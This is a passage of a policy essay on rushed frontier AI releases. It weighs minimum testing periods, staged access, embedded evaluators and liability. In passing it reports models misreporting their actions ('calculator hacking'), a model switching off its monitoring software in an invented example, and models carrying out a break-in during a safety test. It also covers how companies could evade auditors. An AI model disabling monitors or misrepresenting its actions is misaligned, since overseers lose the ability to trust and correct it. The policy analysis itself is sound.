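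Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI show what such a score could look like in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. From these replies, they predicted how often the new model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then measured the actual rates after its release. The predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated across several releases.

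The errors in these predictions could also help researchers compare releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. If developers published such predictions for every release, researchers could check whether those made in a hurry were less accurate. They would need to allow for technical causes, because most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the real product.

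Misbehaviour rates can also change after release. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Researchers should therefore compare models over the same number of weeks after launch and record every change to those instructions.

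Outsiders could avoid some of these difficulties by giving every model the same set of past conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, using 100,000 conversations for each of three models. Their predictions of which of two models would behave better in real use were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That accuracy is modest, but the method removes differences in the number of users and in press attention, and it works across developers.

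A million conversations with one model make its score more precise, but researchers still need data from other releases to find out whether short testing goes with bad scores. Average behaviour is also a poor guide to rare disasters, so researchers should keep counting serious safety problems even if there are too few to answer the question.

### Studies so far

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing safety problems after rushed and unhurried releases of frontier models. The closest experiment on AI races is the online game run by Fernández Domingos and Han, who say direct empirical evidence on such races is limited.

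Two other studies have part of the necessary data. The robotic health attendant study scored 72 models and related the scores to release date and size, but not to testing time. Williams and colleagues measured behaviour before and after release, but for only four deployments, all from OpenAI. Adding testing times to either dataset would be a good start, though finding any effect would take more than four deployments.

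Researchers who compare rushed and unhurried releases should publish their analysis plan before looking at the results, because there are several reasonable ways to define a rushed release, a safety problem and a fair comparison group. If they made 20 independent comparisons and rushing had no effect, they would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold.

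### The data developers would have to publish

Much of the missing information already exists in company calendars and testing logs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks for some of it: whether testers had a different version from the released one, when they ran the tests, who received the results at each stage, and whether any evaluations went unreported. To study the effect of hurry, researchers would also need developers to provide:

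1. The original release date, every later change to it, and the reason for each change.
2. The time the developer promised each tester, and the time each tester got with each version.
3. The tests it planned but shortened or dropped.
4. The models it postponed or cancelled after testing had begun.
5. The date on which it learned of any rival's launch that affected its plans.
6. Weekly use of each model, along with misbehaviour rates that it measured in the same way before and after release.
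7. Dated records of safety problems, changes to the model's instructions and changes to the company's safety policy.

Companies won't want rivals to see their launch plans, so a company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its planned date on the day it sets the date. It would make the fingerprint from the date and some secret random text, so that nobody could find the date by trying every day of the year. After the launch, the company would publish the date and the random text, and anyone could check that they matched the fingerprint. It could give the reasons for any change to the date to a university or regulator in confidence.

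Partial publication would itself confound the comparison. Stanford HAI reports that the most capable AI systems are also the least transparent. If only careful developers publish their testing times, the study will include few badly rushed releases and may find little harm from rushing. Every developer in the study should therefore report the same items for every release, including those that reflect badly on it.

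## Choosing a minimum testing period or another remedy

Lawmakers may have to act before anyone has measured how much harm hurried releases cause. The most direct remedy is a minimum evaluation period, which bars a company from releasing a model, or using it for a stated purpose, until testers have had it for a fixed time. Under a four-week minimum, a company couldn't respond to a rival's launch by cutting its outside testing to one week.

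Two detailed proposals for a waiting period appeared in November 2026. Both mainly restrict how a company uses a new model internally, so neither would guarantee more testing before public release. But anyone writing a rule to guarantee that testing would face the same choices about how long the wait lasts, what it blocks, when it starts, which models it covers and who checks compliance.

### A waiting rule, day by day

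Under annawang's proposal of November 11, a developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it wanted its staff to use. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For a fixed number of calendar days after the filing, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. This period would initially be 10 days and might later rise to 90.

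Here is an invented example with a ten-day wait, in which the developer keeps training the model while testers work:

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 4 | The developer files the hash of checkpoint A, and testers start work |
| January 11 | After another week of training, the developer files checkpoint B |
| January 12 | Testers find that A sometimes switches off the software that monitors it |
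| January 14 | The wait for A ends |
| January 18 | The developer files checkpoint C, which it has trained to leave the monitor alone |
| January 21 | The wait for B ends |
| January 28 | The wait for C ends |

With a 90-day wait, staff could use A from April 4, B from April 11 and C from April 18.

By January 14, testers know that A has a dangerous fault, but a rule that only required a waiting period would still let staff start using A. Somebody therefore needs the power to extend the wait when the results are bad.

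The repair also restarts the minimum testing period, because C has a new hash. Ten more days may be tolerable, but under a 90-day rule a developer that repaired a fault on day 80 would have to wait until day 170, so it might decide to leave small faults unrepaired.

The waiting period could instead start with the first checkpoint, or with any checkpoint similar enough to the one the company ends up using. A company could easily exploit the first rule by filing a half-trained model in January and having a model by April that its testers hardly know. The similarity rule would allow small repairs without restarting the wait, but someone would have to decide what counts as similar. A reasonable compromise would be to start the full wait with a nearly finished checkpoint and require a shorter wait after each repair, long enough to repeat the tests that the repair could affect.

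A company could also file a hash and then leave the model idle for nine of the ten days. A testing rule should therefore start the count when testers get working access, and set minimums for staff and computing power as well as time.

### What has to wait

A waiting period can block further training, internal use, public release or some combination of these. annawang would let training continue. If the wait also blocked training of the next checkpoint, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Improvements in training methods would also accumulate during the wait, so the next model's capabilities might increase by a larger and less predictable amount.

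The case for restricting internal use is that a model can do damage before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that a company's own staff could misuse a powerful model, that the model could act against its developer's wishes, and that someone could steal its weights. A wait before internal use would reduce some of these risks, but it wouldn't prevent theft. It also wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models carried it out during a safety test, and annawang's rule would allow such tests.

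On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed a narrower restriction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as one of five principles for US legislation. A company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models for a period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones.

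Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, it applies to each new model that "advances the frontier" and covers research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors.

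Both waits delay a model's use in AI research but not its public release. Under the 14-day rule alone, Anthropic could sell a new model to customers on the first day while its own researchers were still waiting to use it. The wait would improve testing before release only if the company also delayed the release.

Some critics of delay would prefer the public to get models first. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project's notes, argues that delaying only the public release of a model may make things worse. The company's staff would keep using the model to build a stronger one, while outside researchers couldn't study it and society would have less warning of what's coming. The post concedes that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that releasing it lets rivals use it in their own research.

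In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their internal research. This would close the gap in access between insiders and everyone else, but it could make testing worse, because a company that wanted a new model for its own research would have another reason to rush the public release. The rule would be safer with a minimum testing period before release.

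### How much a research wait slows AI

Most replies to Amodei's proposal have been about whether it would slow AI development enough. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated its effect using a mathematical model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months.

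The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose the new model triples the speed of research and the old one multiplies it by 2.5. During a 60-day wait, the company would complete 150 days' worth of ordinary research instead of 180. It could make up the missing 30 days' worth in ten days with the new model, so the wait would set it back by only those ten days. Each new generation has to wait too, so the total delay grows.

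The AI Futures Project made its own estimates, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports. The two sets use different milestones:

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months or more | 126 days |
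| 90 days | About 2 months | Up to about 5 months | No estimate given |

The first two columns of delays come from Lifland, who gives a single range for waits of 60 to 90 days. The last column comes from Gould and Bostock. Their agreement isn't independent confirmation, since both rely on the same group's modelling. Lifland also stresses that the estimates are very uncertain and rest on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

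Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waits wouldn't add that much time. Lifland welcomes the waits but wants longer ones, and limits on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China.

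These are serious objections to using the wait to slow AI, but if the aim is better testing, a small effect on overall progress is an advantage. In the invented example, testers could get 60 days with the new model while the company lost only ten days of research. That makes the rule easier to accept, provided the company uses the 60 days for testing and doesn't release the model in the meantime.

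### How long a test should last

The European Union's code of practice has the clearest official figure for testing time. According to miclchen, Appendix 3.4 describes "at least 20 business days", or about four weeks, as appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluation, gives the same number for substantially new systems.

The European code's 20-day figure is much weaker than a legal minimum. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary, though it is meant to help companies comply with the binding AI Act. The word "most" also allows shorter tests, and evaluators need not spend all 20 days on the final checkpoint.

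The code's rule on outside evaluators has exceptions too. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can do without outside evaluators if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, but a company in a hurry might look for an evaluator a week before launch, find that everyone suitable was busy, and claim the second. Regulators could prevent this by asking when the search began.

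The right length depends on what delay costs and how much harm a missed flaw could do. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of containing a flaw that takes testers 60 days to find on average, and that the company fixes whatever they find. If testers have the same chance of finding the flaw each day, the expected benefit of one more day of testing after t days is

0.5 × (1/60) × exp(−t/60) × harm from the flaw

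Suppose each day of delay costs the company and its users $2 million in total. Further testing stops being worthwhile after about 13 days if the flaw would cause $300 million of harm, and after about 86 days if it would cause $1 billion. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why a single minimum will be too long for some models and too short for others.

A rule could instead set a short minimum for small updates and a longer one for models with major new abilities in biology or hacking. The longer minimum would leave time for slow tests, such as trials with human participants.

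Any minimum testing period delays users' access to a better model, even when testers find nothing wrong. A hospital or a team defending a computer network, for example, may have good uses for that model. In principle, the agency that sets the minimum should estimate what users lose from the delay as well as the harm that testing prevents.

### Which models it covers

A 90-day wait is much harder on a small company than on a large one. A start-up with $20 million in the bank that spends $2 million a month would spend 30% of its money during the wait. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, raised a similar objection to Amodei's plan and called it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies are shaping rules their smaller rivals can't afford. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his complaint that such costs are bearable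 for a big laboratory with a single family of models but unworkable for the many small, custom models that businesses use.

Sacks is right that testing has large fixed costs, but how much they hurt smaller firms depends on which models the rule covers. Amodei's proposed wait would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. Anthropic's earlier *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A small firm that adapts an existing model would fall well below these limits.

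Size limits have a different problem, since a small firm's model can be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry particularly about small models that anyone can download and modify. Anthropic's plan allows for a later switch to a threshold based on what models can do, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. Such a threshold would be a better guide to risk, but someone would have to test a model to know whether the full rule applied to it.

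annawang's proposal already works this way. It covers a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum level of ability would exempt harmless models, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

Comparing each new model with the last one that went through the waiting period makes it harder for a company to avoid the rule through a series of small improvements. Suppose "substantially" means five points on a capability scale, and that earlier model scored 160. The company could release models that scored 162 and 164 without waiting, but it would have to wait before releasing one that scored 166, even though that model was only two points better than its predecessor.

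Lawmakers would still have to decide whether to compare a new model with the company's own previous model or with all companies' models. Under the second option, only companies with the most advanced models would have to wait. That would help smaller firms catch up, but it would also exempt a company rushing to match a rival's model, which is the very case a rule about competitive deadlines should cover.

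### Emergencies and routine repairs

A 90-day wait can be more dangerous than an early release if a model already in use is causing damage and its developer has just trained a safer replacement. For such cases, annawang would let the auditor approve one named checkpoint for one specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the approval.

The exception should not cover commercial emergencies. Some companies' safety policies let them adjust their safeguards after a rival's release. A similar clause here would remove the protection when testers needed it most.

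Ordinary software companies have the same difficulty with repairs. *The Freeze Paradox* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), a summary of a talk by Netflix employees Prachi Jain and Sandhya Narayan, describes the problems caused when a company stops all changes after a failure. Security fixes have to wait, and when the freeze ends, a backlog of changes goes live at once. A blanket testing period could have the same effect on AI models if it held up small repairs. The rule could let companies tighten filters immediately and test other small changes for a day or two, and require the full wait only for new models.

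### Who checks

The hash lets an auditor confirm that the checkpoint in use is the one the company filed. It doesn't show that anyone tested the checkpoint properly, or that staff didn't secretly use a different one during the wait. The auditor would also need records of who used which model and the right to inspect the company's computers.

Outsiders have even less information. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that they can't confirm that the system an inspector examined is the one people are using, or that the inspection record is complete.

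Better cryptography may help inspectors check compliance with a waiting rule. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way for a company to commit to a model and then prove that the model produced a particular response. If every answer that researchers used carried such a proof, inspectors could see whether any came from a model still in its waiting period. But a company could cheat by running the forbidden model on other machines and keeping those answers out of its records, so inspectors would still need to know how the company was using its computing power.

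The auditor should also keep the filing dates confidential. If rivals learned that a company had filed a hash on January 4 under a 90-day rule, they would know that April 4 was the earliest it could use the model. They could then schedule their own launches before that date, so the rule would create a new competitive deadline.

### When the minimum becomes the norm

Drug approvals bunch up before the FDA's deadlines, which suggests that a date in a rule can change behaviour more than intended. Those deadlines are maximums, but a minimum testing period could have a similar effect. A company that would have tested for 40 days might stop at day 20 because the law requires only 20.

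A minimum testing period could improve testing overall even if it lowers the average testing time, because extra days help most when tests are short. Suppose five models would have had ten days of testing and another five would have had 40, an average of 25. A 20-day minimum adds ten days for each of the first five. If three of the others then drop from 40 days to 20, the average falls to 24. But if each model had a flaw that took 15 days to find on average, testers would find it in about 7.8 of the ten models instead of 7.1. If all five of the longer tests shrank to 20 days, testers would find it in about 7.4, which would erase most of the gain.

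Lawmakers could weaken this pull by requiring the company to explain why it stopped testing each model. An auditor could then ask for more time if the tests were still finding new problems on the last day.

Carpenter's team favoured more reviewers over tighter deadlines. An AI company could similarly spend more on testers, harnesses and computing power to test more thoroughly without launching later. Anthropic has moved in this direction. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. More staff can't speed up every test, and a company under pressure can move them back, so a minimum testing period may still be useful for the slow tests.

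Drug regulators have also added time to reviews. When Congress renewed the fee law in 2012, the FDA began counting the review period for new drugs from the date it accepts an application for review, about 60 days after the company submits it. The deadline is therefore 12 months after submission instead of ten for a standard drug, and eight months instead of six for a priority drug. Reviewers also began meeting with the company more often during the review.

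The consulting firm Eastern Research Group evaluated the new process for the FDA and found that a larger share of applications won approval in the first round than before. That can make up for a later deadline. If a second round takes ten months, for example, raising the first-round approval rate by 20 percentage points would save an average of two months per drug. But the extra meetings may have helped as much as the extra time, and a higher approval rate doesn't show that the drugs were safer.

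No published study appears to have tested whether the later deadline reduced withdrawals or boxed warnings. Researchers could use the change to test whether deadlines affect safety. A standard drug approved in month 11 or 12 had missed its deadline before 2012 but narrowly met it after the change. If deadline pressure causes safety problems, drugs approved in those two months should have become riskier after 2012, even though reviewers had spent the same time on them.

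### Alternatives to a fixed period

Other remedies act on different parts of the chain from a rival's launch to shorter testing, missed problems and harm. The table compares them with a minimum period before public release:

| Remedy | Where it acts | How a company could game it | Cost to users and smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum testing period | A rival's launch can no longer cut testing below the minimum | Give testers an early checkpoint or poor access | Everyone waits, even for a safe model, and small firms can least afford to |
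| Release on conditions | A short test no longer leads to a launch with problems unfound or unfixed | Choose easy tests, or retry until the model passes | A safe model may come out quickly, but proof is expensive for a small firm |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders can see a rival's launch shorten testing, and object | Keep important decisions out of their sight | Little delay, but hosting evaluators takes up more of a small firm's staff |
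| Staged access | Faults that testers missed reach fewer people | Call a wide release a preview | Most users wait, while chosen partners get a head start |
| Duties after release | The company has to deal with faults before they do more harm | Avoid looking for incidents | No delay at launch, but one large claim could bankrupt a small firm |

Several of these remedies would work well together. For example, a company could be required to meet certain conditions and complete a minimum testing period, with embedded evaluators checking both.

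### Conditions instead of dates

A rule based on conditions would let a company release a model once it had shown that specific risks were low, however long that took. If the company skipped a required test because a rival had launched a model, it could not release its own until it had the test result.

Companies already set conditions for some of their own decisions. Constantin reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei described the pause as a way to keep safety and security work in step with development. OpenAI's leaders have called for a broader requirement that companies prove their safeguards work before they build AI beyond each agreed level of intelligence.

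It is hard to decide what counts as proof. Lifland argues that disputes over whether to block a model are unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risk is still so weak. He supports giving the government the power to block models anyway, since the alternative is trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits. But the AI Futures Project opposes relying on judgements about which models to block to pace AI development as a whole, and prefers limits on computing power.

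A company could also meet a condition by submitting models until one passes. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe model 10% of the time, and a company submits five slightly different unsafe checkpoints, there is a 41% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are independent. Requiring the company to file the hash of every checkpoint before testing, as annawang proposes, would let the auditor count the failures.

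A company might also meet the conditions with a hurried test that was too weak to find anything. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* suggests treating this as a violation. If an independent evaluator didn't have enough time or access for a sound evaluation, a government agency could seek a fine or stop the company from releasing further models until it corrected the problem. This is more flexible than a fixed number of days but easier to dispute, because the company and the evaluator may disagree about how much time was enough. A minimum of 20 business days, with a duty to allow more when the evaluator gives good reasons, would settle the easy cases and leave the agency to judge the rest.

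Requiring proof of safety could let a safe model reach users sooner than a 90-day rule would, but if nobody knows how to meet the requirement, it would delay a useful model indefinitely. A smaller firm may also struggle to pay for the proof even if its model is as safe as a large rival's.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators who have roughly the same access as its employees. The White House accord that several companies signed in September encouraged similar steps.

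The main advantage of these evaluators is that they can see how the company makes decisions. An outside tester who gets one week may never learn that the company had planned four. An evaluator who reads the launch schedule and attends the meetings could see the company move the date, ask why, and record which tests it dropped. This remedy would produce the best evidence on whether rivals' launches shorten testing.

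Evaluators can see a bad decision without being able to stop it. In October, for example, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions but couldn't publish the missing evidence. Evaluators would be more useful if they could alert a regulator before a launch and publish their objections afterwards.

Companies could get around embedded evaluators by choosing friendly ones or by making the important decisions in private conversations. After months of working alongside a company's managers, evaluators might also start to see its problems as the managers do. Anthropic's framework partly addresses what it calls "evaluator shopping" by suggesting that a government agency could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. Paying evaluators from a common industry fund would also make them less dependent on any one company.

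Evaluators can work while the company trains the model, so they need not delay a launch. But answering their questions takes staff time. If it occupies two people, that is 7% of the workforce at a company of 30 and 0.04% at a company of 5,000. Small firms could share an evaluator who visits each one before a major launch.

### Staged access

In staged access, a company first gives a new model to a limited group and widens access as it learns more. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6, which the government had requested, lasted less than six weeks.

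Anthropic kept Claude Mythos back for longer. Its staff began using the first version on February 24, and four months later some partners had access but the public still didn't. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this delay was unnecessary because Mythos didn't pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. The case for waiting is stronger if the aim is also to prevent smaller harms, such as break-ins by criminals.

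A preview can reveal faults that are too rare for ordinary tests to catch. If 1,000 partners each have 20 conversations a day with a model for two weeks, they will have 280,000 in total. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations would probably turn up about three times. A preview can still miss some faults, because partners are often businesses and security specialists, who are unlikely to use the model as a lonely teenager would.

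Staged access may also ease competitive pressure. A company that worries about looking slow can answer a rival's launch by announcing a preview, and keep testing before the full release. This would help less if customers care only about which model they can use today. The company could also call a release to a million people a "preview". A rule would need to cap the number of users at each stage and require a new decision, with new test results, before the company expanded access.

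A limited release lets large partners start building products weeks before their smaller competitors, and *Beware delaying public deployment* estimates that it loses most of the benefits of a public one. The government, which took part in the GPT-5.6 preview, hasn't published its testing framework, so a small developer can't know in advance what officials would want to see or how long they would take. Public criteria and a time limit would make the process fairer, but approval should not be automatic when the time runs out, because that would put officials under the same pressure as the FDA's reviewers.

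### Duties after release

Some remedies let companies launch when they like but hold them responsible afterward, for example by requiring them to monitor their models, report incidents, repair faults or pay for harm. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and to publish a report on their models' risks at least every six months. The European code has shorter deadlines for the worst incidents, such as two days for those that affect critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

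These duties mostly affect the last step, by limiting the harm from problems that testers missed. A company can weaken them by not looking hard for problems, since a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't start until someone finds one. Regulators could require a minimum level of monitoring and accept reports from users and outside researchers.

Sacks opposes a system of government approval and would rely mainly on product liability, the law that makes companies pay when their products injure people. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that stricter European liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless.

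Liability can also affect testing before launch, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for faults. Where the law requires proof of carelessness, records of a test that a company cut short to beat a rival could be powerful evidence in court. The company might keep fewer records as a result, so lawmakers should require it to preserve its original test plan.

Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and opposes letting companies escape lawsuits by showing that they followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but insufficient on its own, because it doesn't give companies strong enough reasons to be careful. This is partly because a company can't pay more than it has. If a model causes $10 billion of damage and its developer is worth $1 billion, the victims or the public bear most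 of the loss, and the developer's managers have too little reason to prevent it.

Users get new models soonest under this approach, and small firms don't have to pay for a long wait before their first sale. They may have to buy expensive insurance instead. The approach suits hosted models better than downloadable ones, which the developer can't recall.
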